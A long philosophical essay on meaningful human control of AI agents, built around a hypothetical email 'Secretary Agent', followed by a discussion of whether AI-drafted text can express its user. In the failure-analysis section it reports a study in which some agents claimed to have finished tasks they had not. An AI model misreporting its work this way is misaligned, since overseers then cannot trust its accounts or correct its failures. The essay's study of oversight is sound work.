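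If the agent handles 40 items an hour and she takes a minute to check each one before approving it, she spends 40 minutes of every hour on her mail and might as well answer it herself. She could instead review the results from time to time, but by then the harm may be done.

Checking actions one at a time could also miss their combined effect, which may matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent receives 50 requests for meetings in a week, 10 of them from students. It declines 12, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already taken. If 8 of the 12 came from students, it has turned away 80% of the students and 10% of everyone else. The woman cares about mentoring and would be appalled, yet she might have approved each refusal. Similarly, the agent might have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, but end up sending half a dozen people a paper that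 was meant to stay confidential.

In both cases the agent responds to proximal reasons but misses the distal ones, such as her commitment to her students. Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight", in which she sets the conditions for the agent's work beforehand and revises them after inspecting what it did. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of an agent, so she has to do more of the supervision before and after it acts. She still intervenes, mainly when a condition she set in advance requires it.

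People have long delegated work to human assistants in much the same way. But a human secretary picks up what matters in an office, and his employer can ask him whether he understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think neither method is reliable with an AI agent. A language model can explain very well why something matters, but the agent may still not act accordingly. Its owner has to spell out much of what a human assistant would pick up.

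### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a "normative agenda". It contains four kinds of content, which might look like this for the Secretary Agent:

| Content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep my correspondence moving. If time is short, students come before journalists. |
| Authorisation boundaries | You may decline meetings. You may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript. |
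| Considerations | I am responsible for my students' progress, and other groups trust us with confidential work. |
| Escalation triggers | Ask me if a request is unlike any you have handled, or if you have declined three students in a week. |

The third row is there because rules can't cover every case. The owner might let the agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists, and then an old collaborator writes to her as a journalist. She could add an exception, but she could never list them all. If the agenda also gives the reasons for its rules, the agent can use them as a guide in cases she did not foresee.

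Writing the agenda does not ensure that the agent follows it, so Baum and colleagues look to three kinds of mechanism. Training can shape how the agent responds to reasons, restrictions inside the agent can deny it certain tools, and outside barriers can stop it or call a human. For example, a ban on sending manuscripts is much safer if the agent cannot access the folder that contains them.

The owner also doesn't have to get everything right at the start. Perhaps she left students out of her first agenda. When she reads through a week of refusals, she discovers a priority she had always held but never put into words, and she adds it. Baum and colleagues call this cycle of specification, action and inspection a spiral because each round should refine the agenda. Other people can contribute too, since a student who keeps getting refusals may notice the pattern before the owner does.

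The agenda also lets Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp's worry that a reason which counts for everyone can't show whose reasons a system tracks. Everyone may have some reason to want students to get good supervision, but this woman has a particular duty to these students because she is their supervisor, and that duty enters the agenda through her role. The answer works in her case, but Baum and colleagues accept that it limits their account to cases in which someone has such a role.

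### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the owner wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the agent's work conscientiously, but the agent still exposed a collaborator's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. On Matthias's view, there is a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues say that she still owes the collaborator an answer. They call this "strict moral answerability", a concept their co-author Maximilian Kiener developed in earlier work. As in law, "strict" means that the obligation does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

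Having to answer for what happened is different from deserving blame. The owner might justify what happened by showing that the agent did nothing wrong, or offer an excuse, admitting that something went wrong but explaining why blaming her would be unfair. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. The people whose interests the agenda should have protected, such as the collaborator or a neglected student, are entitled to demand an answer.

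The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for what reflects their own judgment, and only if they had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against it. The owner had no such opportunity, because she could not have foreseen the leak. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The owner could take precautions against leaks in general, and doing so already responds to the reasons against leaks.

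This is convincing up to a point. Someone who sends an agent to handle other people's confidential work should have to answer for it if that work leaks. She can explain her agenda and her precautions, but if the agent is opaque, she may be unable to say why it sent the draft. Baum and colleagues hold that the collaborator still has a claim to an answer even then. In terms of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four gaps, Baum and colleagues' proposal ensures that someone owes an account, but that account may explain little, and there may still be nobody to blame.

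### Four places where it can fail

When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues ask where the link between the owner's reasons and the agent's behaviour broke. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Failure | What might happen | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The owner never says that students have priority | The owner |
| Translation | She says so, but the software turns it into a crude rule about messages containing the word "student" | The provider |
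| Compliance | The ban on sending manuscripts reaches the agent intact, but the agent sends one anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices that the agent is turning students away | The owner if she did not read the records, the provider if they were unreadable |

More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that more responsibility for the provider need not mean less for the owner. Each can owe the student a full answer, which leaves the practical question of whom she should ask first.

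Baum and colleagues cite a study of working agents in which some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. An owner who inspects an agent's work only by reading its summary could therefore miss the failures she is looking for. She needs records that do not depend on the agent's account. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should wait to deploy agents in high-risk settings if current technology can't support this kind of oversight there.

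### Luck and the appearance of control

An agenda and a pile of inspection records can make it look as if someone is in control when no one is. Baum and colleagues admit that people could go through the whole process just to satisfy a regulator, and claim only that their requirements make this pretence easier to recognise. The tracking condition suggests a more direct check. The owner could run the agent on old mail in a test environment, change one entry in the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should. If she gives students priority and the agent turns away just as many of them as before, the agenda is not controlling it.

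Automation bias can also return when the owner inspects the agent's records. After a month of reading uneventful records, she will probably start to skim. If the agent sorts the records by importance, she will again see its judgment before forming her own. She would do better to pick some days at random and, for each one, decide what she would have done before looking at what the agent did.

Luck raises a different problem. Two owners might both forget to mention manuscripts, but someone asks only the first owner's agent for one, and the agent sends it. Baum and colleagues accept that their framework changes where luck matters but does not remove it, since the outcome now depends on whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that came up. They reply that bad luck does not amount to fault, because the first owner has to answer either way and can still offer an excuse if her omission was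 reasonable.

That protects her from unfair blame, but nobody will ask the second owner to explain herself. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's idea of a control gap, which Baum and colleagues adopt, treats the two owners more evenly. If the risk was unacceptable, both had the same gap from the day they switched their agents on, and either would have found it by testing her agent with a few sample requests.

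### Designing the agent for control

An owner can set an agenda only if the agent's designers have made that possible. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translate tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards, each of which is a matter of degree. They illustrate the properties with self-driving cars and hiring software, and regard all four as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control.

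The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which the system must stay within. Car makers already define the roads and weather in which a self-driving car can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask where it *ought* to work, because a tool can be used for things it isn't meant for, as when someone injures a person with a hammer. The Secretary Agent could surely write to a colleague whose husband has died, or tell a job applicant that the group has chosen someone else. Its designers and owner would have to decide whether it should, and stop it from writing the letters they want a person to write.

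Second, the people and the AI need compatible representations of the task, the context and each other's limits. In hiring, everyone has to mean the same thing by "competence". For the Secretary Agent, the critical word is probably "routine". A student's two-line request to postpone a meeting may look routine to the agent when the owner, who knows the student, would see a sign of trouble. The owner needs to know that the agent can miss such signs, and the agent needs enough information about her students to recognise when to ask her.

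The third property requires that people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. If the university chose the agent and locked its settings, the owner lacks the authority to correct it, and much of the responsibility belongs to the university. If she can change everything but has no time to read the records, she has the authority to correct the agent but not the ability.

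This seems to conflict with strict answerability, under which she must answer even for a leak she could not have foreseen. The two are compatible if the limit applies to blame and the duty to answer depends on her ability to take precautions. If the university had fixed all of an owner's precautions, she should be able to refer the collaborator to the university for most of the answer.

Finally, explicit links should connect the agent's actions to human decisions. When the owner lets the agent decline meetings, she should realise that she is responsible for what follows, and anyone who later investigates a refusal should be able to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which requires only that some human has the right understanding. The Secretary Agent would have to record, for every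 message, which agenda entry it applied, who wrote that entry and when. A student who asked why she had been turned away three times could then learn whether the reason was her supervisor's instruction, the provider's default setting, or something no human had decided.

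## What it is to express oneself

The head of the research group could control everything her Secretary Agent sends without any of its letters expressing her. Robbins and Blundell (2025) hold in *Losing Our Voice?* that generative AI has no feelings or views to express. This leaves open whether a person can express her own in words she did not produce. People were trying to do so with greeting cards and hired speechwriters long before computers. Whether this works depends on what expression is. Mitchell Green thinks it is a way of showing other people what we think and feel, while R. G. Collingwood thought it was a way of finding that out for ourselves.

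### Green: showing what is within

Green's book *Self-Expression* (2007) treats expression as a kind of signal. On his definition, which Witek (2021), in *Self-Expression in Speech Acts*, quotes, a person expresses a state when:

1. she is in that state
2. it is a thought, feeling or experience of a kind she can know by introspection
3. something she does shows the state
4. the same behaviour signals it.

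To show something is to make knowledge of it available to a suitable observer. Calculations can show that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy, and a drawing can show what a house looks like. Signalling also requires design, meaning that the behaviour's purpose is to convey the information. Bäckström explains in *Must Expression Be Instrumental?* (2021) that Green allows for design by natural selection and social convention as well as by individuals. A poisonous frog's bright colours, for example, are a signal designed by natural selection.

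According to Green, a blush shows embarrassment but does not express it, because blushing seems to be a side effect of the body's reaction to stress. He accepts that biologists might prove him wrong. A faked scowl does not express anger either, because there is no anger to show. On this account, nobody can express a feeling they don't have, however well they choose their words.

Green argues that an apology can show what a speaker feels, even though words are easy to fake, because people hold each other to norms of sincerity. These norms make a false apology or promise risky, and so make a true one better evidence. In a 2008 essay, Green adds that an expressive act must be of a kind that reliably indicates the person's inner state. Tears can show grief because most of us cannot cry at will, but they would not be reliable in a community of actors who could. A person's tears could therefore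 stop expressing grief if her neighbours learned to cry at will.

*Expressing, meaning, showing, and intending to indicate*, a reply to Green, argues that self-expression requires a person to intend to indicate her state, but not to show it. For example, a shy father might mutter "not bad" to convey enormous pride without anyone noticing the pride. Green would have to say that he failed to express it, unless someone who knew him well could have noticed it. Most people would probably say that he did express it, but badly, which favours the reply.

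### Collingwood: finding out what one feels

Collingwood (1938), in *The Principles of Art*, starts earlier, with someone who is disturbed but cannot yet say more than "I don't know what I feel". She gets out of this state by expressing herself, in words or another medium, which makes her conscious of what she feels. The feeling need not go away. A man who imagines kicking his enemy downstairs may work off his anger, but if he puts it into bitter words instead, he is still angry and now understands that he is.

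It follows that a person can't express a feeling by carrying out a plan. A joiner knows the measurements of a table before he cuts the wood, but someone who knew exactly which feeling she was going to express would already have expressed it. Collingwood concludes that there is no technique for expression. He also thinks that a speaker addresses herself first and that other people in effect overhear her, though he later gives the audience a larger part.

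Expressing a feeling also differs from describing it. "I am angry" classifies a feeling, but this anger, with this person and for this cause, is probably not quite like any other. To express it is to make its peculiarities clear, so a writer who wants to express terror should avoid calling its cause "dreadful". Dorit Bar-On's work on avowals, statements about one's own present state of mind, suggests that the line is less sharp. Someone who blurts out "I'm so angry with you" describes her anger, but may also express it as directly as if she had shouted. Collingwood could still say that the sentence reveals little about her particular anger.

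The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* objects that his theory would prevent an artist from setting out to write a tragedy, because she could not know beforehand which emotions she would express. In ordinary life, too, a widow may know what she feels before she writes to a friend. Collingwood would answer that she has already expressed it in her head, since he thinks that becoming conscious of an emotion and expressing it are the same thing. This answer protects the theory but makes it require less of the letter, since the widow might work out her feelings on a long walk and then look for a text that fits them.

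### Where the two accounts part

Bäckström uses a scene from George Eliot's *Middlemarch* to argue against Green. Rosamond Vincy listens in silence to unwelcome news, then turns her neck in a way that, to those who know her, means perfect obstinacy. Bäckström asks us to suppose that Rosamond had no clear obstinacy before she moved, and that it took shape in the movement. The turn of the neck could hardly have been designed to convey a state that did not yet exist. Green must either deny that the gesture expresses her obstinacy or loosen "design" to mean only that other people can understand it.

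Witek, who largely works within Green's framework, allows for something similar in speech. He distinguishes thoughts people have before they speak from thoughts that exist only because people express them. An expert who has to settle a question in a debate may form her opinion as she gives it. Green's followers can therefore accept that making a text sometimes helps form the thought. Collingwood thinks people always have to do such work to express an emotion, even if they do it silently.

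On Green's view, a ready-made text can express me, whoever wrote it, if I am in the right state and my use of the text reliably shows that state. On Collingwood's view, I must also have done some of the work of making the feeling clear, and I may not have done that if I only picked a text that sounds right.

### Betraying, asserting and communicating

Suppose Daniel mocked his aunt's singing at a family dinner and now regrets it. When someone mentions the dinner, he turns red. Collingwood agrees with Green that this is not expression, but his reason is that turning red doesn't make the feeling clear to Daniel or anyone else. He applies the same test to actors. The mark of a good actress is that she can make clear what her tears are about, and it doesn't matter much whether they are real.

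Asserting also differs from expressing. If Daniel tells his aunt that he loved her singing but doesn't believe it, he asserts something without expressing a belief. When he groans at the memory of the evening, he can express his shame without asserting anything.

Not all communication is self-expression. In an example that Tumulty discusses in connection with Bar-On, a host unwraps a baker's parcel to show her guests which cake they will have for dessert, but she need not express anything by doing so. Daniel could also express his remorse without communicating it, in a diary that he never lets anyone read. Collingwood would consider this expression complete. Green's account can allow it too, because the diary makes his remorse available to a reader even if no one ever reads it.

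### Using other people's hands and words

Suppose Daniel has broken his wrist and dictates a letter of apology to a friend, who types it. Daniel controls every word, and both accounts count the letter as his. Collingwood says that a tune can be complete in someone's head before anyone writes it down, and the same goes for a letter. But Collingwood also thinks that a painter's experience develops as he paints. If Daniel usually discovers what he means by crossing things out, he may find less to say when he dictates.

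His aunt reads only Portuguese, so he has the letter translated. The translator now chooses every word she will read, and Daniel cannot check any of them. Even so, the translation is largely his expression, because it depends on what he wrote in much the way that the tracking condition requires. If he had confessed to envy instead of thoughtlessness, a competent translator would have written something different. On Green's view, the translation can show his remorse if it is accurate. Collingwood would add that Daniel did the work of understanding his feelings when he wrote the original, but would expect the translation to lose something. If a feeling is as particular as Collingwood thinks, other words may not capture it exactly, and a good translator has to find a way to express it again.

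A politician who delivers a speech by someone else has the opposite kind of control. She can read and change every word, but she did not come up with them. *Lyric Self-Expression*, by Kim and Gibson, examines the philosopher Kendall Walton's view that a speechwriter only mentions the words, as one might write out an example sentence without meaning it. The politician asserts them when she gives the speech, and so commits herself to its contents, whatever she feels about them.

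Delivering the speech is not enough for it to also express the speaker. For Green, she must hold the views in it. An audience that knows about speechwriters will learn little about her feelings from a moving phrase, but may reasonably take a promise as evidence of her intentions, because she will face consequences for breaking it. For Collingwood, expression depends mainly on what happened before she spoke. If she sent back three drafts because none conveyed what she meant, and worked out what she meant along the way, she helped make the speech. If she first saw the text on the teleprompter, she could at most recognise her own view in it.

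Even for Collingwood, however, recognizing one's own feeling in someone else's words can be enough to express it. He holds that someone who reads and understands a poem expresses his own emotions in the poet's words, which "have thus become his own words". The poet worked out how to express the feeling, whereas the reader needed the poet to show him how. Walton similarly describes a poem's words as "ripe for picking". So if Daniel copies out four lines about careless cruelty because they made him see what he had done, they express him on Collingwood's account as well as on Green's. He controls only which lines he chooses and what he uses them for. If he found them by searching for "sorry poem" and hardly read them, Collingwood's reason for calling them his no longer applies.

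Kim and Gibson warn against extending this to every poem. Some poems come out of a particular political or social experience, and a reader who has not had that experience should not simply adopt the "I" as his own. Kim and Gibson also think Walton's model often fits parts of a poem better than the whole. Daniel could borrow a line about shame from a prisoner's poem, but it would be absurd and rather offensive for him to use the entire poem as an account of his week.

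A greeting card is also ready-made, but its maker wants it to suit thousands of buyers. In Collingwood's terms this makes it a product of craft, which aims at a certain kind of emotion, and any similar card would do as well. If Daniel buys one that reads "So sorry for what I did", he controls which card he picks and whether he sends it, but he decides very little of the wording, like Tom's sister when she picks one of several drafts. On Green's view the card can still express his remorse, since that is its conventional purpose, though it shows less if people often send such cards just to be polite. Collingwood would say that the printed words identify a type of regret and leave Daniel's own regret unexpressed.

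Choosing a card might do more than that. Daniel may reject one card because it jokes and another because it begs for forgiveness, and realise that he wants his aunt to sing again. This is the kind of exploration Collingwood describes, even though the shop supplied the options. But his aunt will learn little of this unless he writes it under the printed message.

How much of a text a person can check is a separate matter from how much of it comes from him. Daniel knew every word of the card before he sent it and couldn't read any of the translation, yet the translation is more plausibly his expression because more of it came from him.

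### The apology by one's mother

Finally, Daniel's mother might telephone his aunt and say that he is terribly sorry. If he doesn't know about the call, he has no control over what she says. Her statement may be true and may comfort his aunt, but it only reports his remorse, while expressing his mother's own concern.

Daniel might instead ask her to apologise for him. *Acting on Behalf of Another* (Vandieken, 2022) separates acting as someone's proxy from speaking up in their support, and the request turns the mother from a supporter into a proxy. Daniel could even review her words in advance and cut anything he disliked. On Green's view, the request may express a little remorse because he makes it to show remorse, though it also shows that he would rather not make the call. On Collingwood's view, the words express him only if he has made the feeling in them clear to himself, and he can approve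 a sentence without doing that.

His aunt may feel that something else is missing. Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, imagines that Jack has given away Jill's secret and she asks him whether he told, whether it was wrong, whether he regrets it and whether he will do it again. He answers each question correctly, so she has all the information an apology would give her, but he still has not apologised. For Helmreich, an apology is a way of treating the victim. The offender acts on the view that it was unacceptable to wrong her and that he owes her repair, and he entitles her to hold him to this.

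An apology also does not have to display a feeling. Helmreich describes a man who waits outside an office to apologise. He is fully convinced that he did wrong, but he feels no pang of regret when his victim walks out. He should apologise anyway. A judge who wants evidence of remorse and a victim who wants an apology may therefore be looking for different things in the same letter.

As Daniel's authorised proxy, his mother might be able to commit him in this way, much as a chief executive can apologise for a company. But unlike a company, which has to speak through somebody, Daniel could phone his aunt himself. Helmreich says a wrongdoer owes an apology directly to the victim, so Daniel's aunt can accept everything his mother tells her and still fairly expect to hear from him. If his mother reads out a note he wrote himself, the words express him as fully as the dictated letter did, but his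 aunt may still ask why he didn't ring.

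## The argument that generative AI takes expression out of our control

When Daniel's mother rings his aunt, the apology still comes from a person, though the wrong one. Robbins and Blundell use a similar case, and suggest that the mother might be apologising for how she raised her child. They think an algorithm cannot apologise for anything. In *Losing Our Voice?* they extend this point to love letters, paintings, songs and ordinary emails, and warn that with generative AI we "may be losing meaningful control over the very act of expressing ourselves".

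They connect expression with meaningful human control in only a few lines of their introduction, where they cite Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and Robbins's earlier work. They do not apply tracking or tracing to writing. Almost all of the paper concerns expression, so readers have to work out for themselves what kind of control they might be losing. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People used to express themselves and then use tools, including AI tools, to improve the result.
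2. With generative AI, the machine produces the text or picture and the person edits it.
3. The machine has no emotions, desires, opinions or views.
4. So its output does not express anything.
5. So people who use it to communicate are replacing communication with something else.

Robbins and Blundell call it a category mistake to say that AI communicates. In 2024 Whitney Wolfe Herd, who founded the dating app Bumble, suggested that users' AI "concierges" could go on first dates with one another to find out which users were worth introducing. Robbins and Blundell point out that when two of those users met, they would surely call that meeting their first date.

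They add that the problem will never go away, because it comes from what communication is, not from what computers can do. This claim is too strong, because their definition does not settle whether a future machine could have desires or views. It implies only that a machine with nothing to communicate cannot communicate. For today's chatbots, though, the more doubtful parts of the argument are its claims about what users do.

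### Writing first and editing later

Robbins and Blundell contrast a word processor that suggests a spelling with a chatbot that writes the whole letter. The contrast is real, but people often started from someone else's words before generative AI, as Daniel does when he buys a card. Daniel Kodsi, who edits The Philosophers' Magazine, goes further and counts AI as just one more of the supports that writers have always used. His list of these supports, quoted in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026), includes teachers, editors, friends, templates and stock phrases.

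*Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), an essay published in The Philosophers' Magazine under the name ChatGPT 5.4, defends a similar view. On this view, the purpose of writing is to communicate, and words get their meaning from a shared language, not from the mind that first put them together. The idea that a text should record one person's inner struggle is Romantic, and it suits some lyric poems but not a textbook or a legal brief.

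If Robbins and Blundell are right, the essay itself does not express anyone's view. Readers can still assess its arguments, which supports what it says about argumentative writing. But the essay also grants that diaries, letters, memoirs and lyric poems can invite readers to attend to another mind, so it mostly does not challenge Robbins and Blundell's best examples, which are love letters, apologies and poems. Inframethodology would add academic papers to the exceptions. Scholars publish partly so that their peers can correct how they think, and this works badly if the sentences did not come from their thinking.

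A writer who starts from a machine's draft can also lose more of her own expression than she notices. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, point out that a person's work reflects automatic habits as well as deliberate choices, such as which words she associates with each other or how she blends colours. These habits carry traces of her background and tastes, whereas a model's output tends towards an average. When she edits that output, she can easily correct a false statement, but it is harder to restore her own habits of phrasing because she may not know what they are.

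This is a good reason to care about who writes the first draft, but it doesn't show that a person who edits a draft has given up control of the expression. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) argues that whose work it is depends on whether a person's judgment and reasons shape the work as it develops. Having the first idea, doing most of the manual work or making the final selection can't settle the question. For example, if someone who has observed family life very closely but cannot paint lets AI carry out her picture, she has delegated the execution but not the judgment.

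Robbins and Blundell's own list of AI's practical drawbacks also counts against their argument. They complain that users have to spend time prompting, checking and editing to get the right tone and a personal touch. But users control the output by doing these things, so a man who spends an hour correcting a chatbot's love letter has not simply outsourced it.

### Does the user express nothing?

The step from the machine to its user is the weakest part of the argument. If a chatbot has no feelings, it can't be expressing any, but it doesn't follow that its user can't express hers through it. To reach that conclusion, Robbins and Blundell would need to add the premise that words can express a feeling only if whoever or whatever composed them had that feeling. Daniel's translator is a counterexample. She chose every Portuguese word his aunt read and felt no remorse, but the letter expressed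 his.

They could reply that the translator worked from a letter Daniel had already written. If he had only typed "write an apology to my aunt", the chatbot would have determined most of what the letter said. They could add that when Daniel copies lines from a poem, the poet has already worked out what those lines express, but nobody has done this for the chatbot's sentences unless Daniel does it himself.

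This reply is much better, but it makes the result depend on what Daniel contributes. Robbins and Blundell accept this later in the paper, granting that a person could transform an AI output enough for it to count as human expression. They think much would depend on how many and what kind of creative and normative choices the person had delegated. They would ask whether the person was responding to the AI's output or using the AI to realise an expression of their own.

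After this concession, the claim no longer applies to generative AI in general and has to be judged for each use. That judgment is also less clear-cut than it looks, because a person can do both at once. According to Cao, people often form their reasons while they work. An artist may see a surprising picture, realise she wanted something else, and take the work in a new direction. Collingwood would count this as expression, since he thought people find out what they feel by expressing it.

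Cao therefore adapts the tracking condition to creative work. If a system only had to respond to reasons the artist already had, it could satisfy the condition without leaving her room to change her mind. Cao's version, "dynamic-reflexive tracking", has four requirements:

- The artist's reasons can form and change during the work.
- She can evaluate these changes and accept or reject them, though not necessarily in words.
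- The changes affect what happens next, and are not just a story she tells afterwards.
- She can refuse the system's default direction and start one that it did not offer.

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a cat in boots. The system follows the request, but its default style may determine almost everything else in the picture. If it also learns her tastes, it may keep offering pictures like those she accepted before. It might predict that she likes blue without accounting for her reason for using blue in this picture. She would go on choosing pictures while her own reasons had less and less effect on them. This is probably the clearest sense in which someone could lose meaningful control over expressing herself while still approving every output.

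The second requirement is hard to check. An artist who has come to like the system's style may sincerely believe she thought it over. Cao offers questions she can ask herself, such as which output she would reject even if it were technically impressive. These questions may help, but she could answer them confidently and be wrong.

Sending a text is not enough to make it one's own expression either. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a problem for the idea that people adopt a text as their own speech by pasting it into a social media post. If they do, posting a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) would seem to count as adopting it too. But someone who shares a fake video of a politician is not necessarily saying what the politician appears to say in it.

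### Rie Kudan's novel and the last Beatles song

Robbins and Blundell list several prizewinning works, including a novel and a Beatles song, as evidence of how convincing generative AI has become. Rie Kudan's novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious literary awards, in January 2024. Kudan said that about 5% of it came word for word from ChatGPT, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel*.

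*Qudan Rie* (Itakura, 2025), a later interview, reported that Kudan came up with that number on the spot. She used ChatGPT's text only as material for the answers an AI gives the novel's heroine. She had noticed that talking to ChatGPT was unlike talking to a person, and wanted to express her discomfort about this in a novel.

Kudan's book presents the chatbot's sentences as a chatbot's, much as a novelist might copy a real parking notice into a story. The sentences may express nothing by themselves, but she uses that emptiness to express something of her own. By Robbins and Blundell's test, she was using AI to realise an expression.

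Her next experiment is a harder case. The advertising magazine *Kōkoku* invited her to produce a story with AI writing 95% of it, and most of the sentences in the result, "Shadow Rain", are difficult to call hers. Robbins and Blundell assume that audiences will not know how a human and an AI divided the work, but readers of "Shadow Rain" can find out, because the prompts and the long exchange behind the story are also online.

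The Beatles' "Now and Then" hardly belongs in the debate. Software separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on a 1978 home demo, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI might help the Beatles win their final Grammy* (2025) explained, although Robbins and Blundell describe the song as partly generated by AI. Paul McCartney said in 2023 that "nothing has been artificially or synthetically created", according to FOX 29's *Beatles win Grammy for 'Now and Then' with help of artificial intelligence*. Robbins and Blundell also say that the song won a Grammy in 2023, but it came out that November and won the Grammy for best rock performance on 2 February 2025, as Ohio University noted.

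Giles Martin, who produced the record, compared the work to cleaning an ancient villa at Pompeii, and thinks anything generative should be disqualified from the awards. The software improved something a person had already expressed, which is what Robbins and Blundell say tools used to do.

The song does show that a work can be someone's expression even if they have no control over it. Lennon was dead, so he could not change or refuse the finished record, but the singing is still his. With the Secretary Agent's letters, the user has control, but the letters are not the user's own expression.

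### A medium, a partner or a co-author

Some defenders of AI in creative work reject the idea that the machine takes over from the person. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026) discusses the writer Abi Awomosu, who thinks AI is less like a tool than a medium, something that changes how people think and work simply by existing. Awomosu cares much more about whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the core of a piece than about whether AI was involved. This is close to Cao's view, but Robbins and Blundell could reply that a medium that changes how people think may also change the perspective they bring to it.

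According to Robbins and Blundell, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has discussed a different view, that an artwork can stand alone, so a viewer may understand it as communicating something even if nobody meant it to. Cao describes a more recent argument by Coeckelbergh that once the art world, the media and the public widely accept an AI-generated work as art, it already is art in social practice, whatever criteria philosophers propose. Robbins and Blundell side instead with Leo Tolstoy, who thought that art should infect other people with an emotion the artist has felt.

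Robbins and Blundell did not need to take up this dispute with Coeckelbergh, because a work can move its audience without expressing what its maker felt. Suppose a widow sees a generated picture of an empty kitchen and it helps her understand her own grief. Coeckelbergh may be right that the picture works as art, and Robbins and Blundell may also be right that she learns nothing from it about what anyone else felt.

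Calling the AI a co-author doesn't make up for the lack of a human author. Robbins and Blundell note that academic journals require authors to be accountable for their work. They also cite the view that a collaborator must be an irreplaceable agent who has their own goals, can join or leave the project, and helps decide its purpose. In *Big Tech is wrong*, Moruzzi similarly argues that authorship requires agency, responsibility and expression. If she knocked pots of paint off a warehouse shelf, the splashes might resemble a Jackson Pollock, but she would have caused them without being their author.

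In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) place systems like GPT-4 somewhere between a puppet and an actor who improvises within a director's plan. They agree that present-day AI is not an author, because it neither makes deliberate aesthetic choices nor takes part voluntarily. But when they told GPT-4 to play a girl called Lily and asked whether she could see out of a window, it described a street with old trees and a squirrel, none of which they had put in the scene.

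Moruzzi also reports an objection from the computer scientist Advait Sarkar, who points out that ideas of authorship have changed over time and did not always require an author to be a person. People could broaden the word "author" again, but that would not give readers anyone new to question about what a text means, or give the text a new feeling to express.

The label also affects how people assign credit. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that these systems invite users to experience their outputs as if an agent had produced them, even when they know that none did. Cao cites research by Epstein and colleagues in which describing an AI as an agent shifted some credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developers, even though the artist had made the final selection. An artist who names her software as a co-author may therefore lose some credit to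 the company that developed it.

### Jamie's apology to Kia

Robbins and Blundell draw their ethical objections largely from Davide Battisti. *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (Battisti, 2025) describes an imaginary couple, Jamie and Kia, who are arguing by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads the suggested replies and sends them. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, match what Jamie intends, and end the quarrel. Many people would still feel that Jamie has done something wrong.

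Robbins and Blundell list lack of disclosure, lack of effort and lack of commitment to the relationship as ethical issues with AI, but Battisti thinks that none of them fully explains what Jamie did wrong. Kia may not know that Jamie used ChatGPT, but she might be just as unhappy if Jamie told her. Jamie may have made little effort, but nobody blames people who are good at apologising for finding it easy. A lack of commitment would be more serious, but someone who usually runs away from arguments might turn to ChatGPT precisely because the relationship matters.

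Battisti's own explanation is a lack of authenticity. Someone who has promised their partner to mow the lawn can pay a gardener to do it, because the partner only wants the lawn mowed. But if the partner's sister has died, they can't pay a psychologist to do the consoling, however good the psychologist is, because the partner wants comfort from them. Battisti thinks an apology to a partner is like consolation. It has "second-person authenticity" only if the person apologising goes through the thinking and feeling it requires, and if it fits the character their partner has come to know. ChatGPT could imitate Jamie's style perfectly after reading all their old messages, but Jamie would still not have gone through that process.

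Battisti accepts some uses of AI. Jamie could use ChatGPT to correct grammar, translate a message, or talk through the quarrel before replying to Kia. He also admits that a friend who tells Jamie what to write creates the same problem, but ChatGPT, unlike a friend, is always available and unlikely to refuse.

This argument supports Robbins and Blundell's worry about apologies but not their claim that AI output expresses nothing. Battisti assumes that Jamie is sincere and that the messages match Jamie's intentions. The messages could express Jamie's regret well and still not be what Jamie owes Kia, just as Daniel's aunt may want to hear from him even after his mother has told her everything.

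Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, defends a more careful Jamie, who uses ChatGPT reflectively and shares the authorship. This Jamie keeps refining the prompt, rewrites the replies, and may find words that Jamie couldn't have found alone. In his reply, *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (2025), Battisti accepts that this Jamie is more involved and may be showing real commitment. But he thinks Kia still can't tell which parts came from Jamie, so she may have to wait and see whether Jamie learns to apologise better.

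Here Battisti moves from what Jamie did to what Kia can know. If Jamie did most of the thinking, Kia's problem is that she lacks evidence of it, which Jamie could provide by showing her the prompts and rejected drafts. Disclosure then seems to matter more than Battisti's first discussion suggested, because it can help Kia recognise an apology that Jamie worked on, even though it can't repair one that Jamie left to ChatGPT.

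### Effects on people who don't use AI

Kia's difficulty can spread to people who have never used a chatbot. Robbins and Blundell argue that nobody can escape the effects of generative AI by refusing to use it, because people who refuse will still receive texts that might be AI-generated, and other people will wonder whether AI wrote what they send. Robbins and Blundell predict that people will come to distrust human expression, value it less and attempt it less often.

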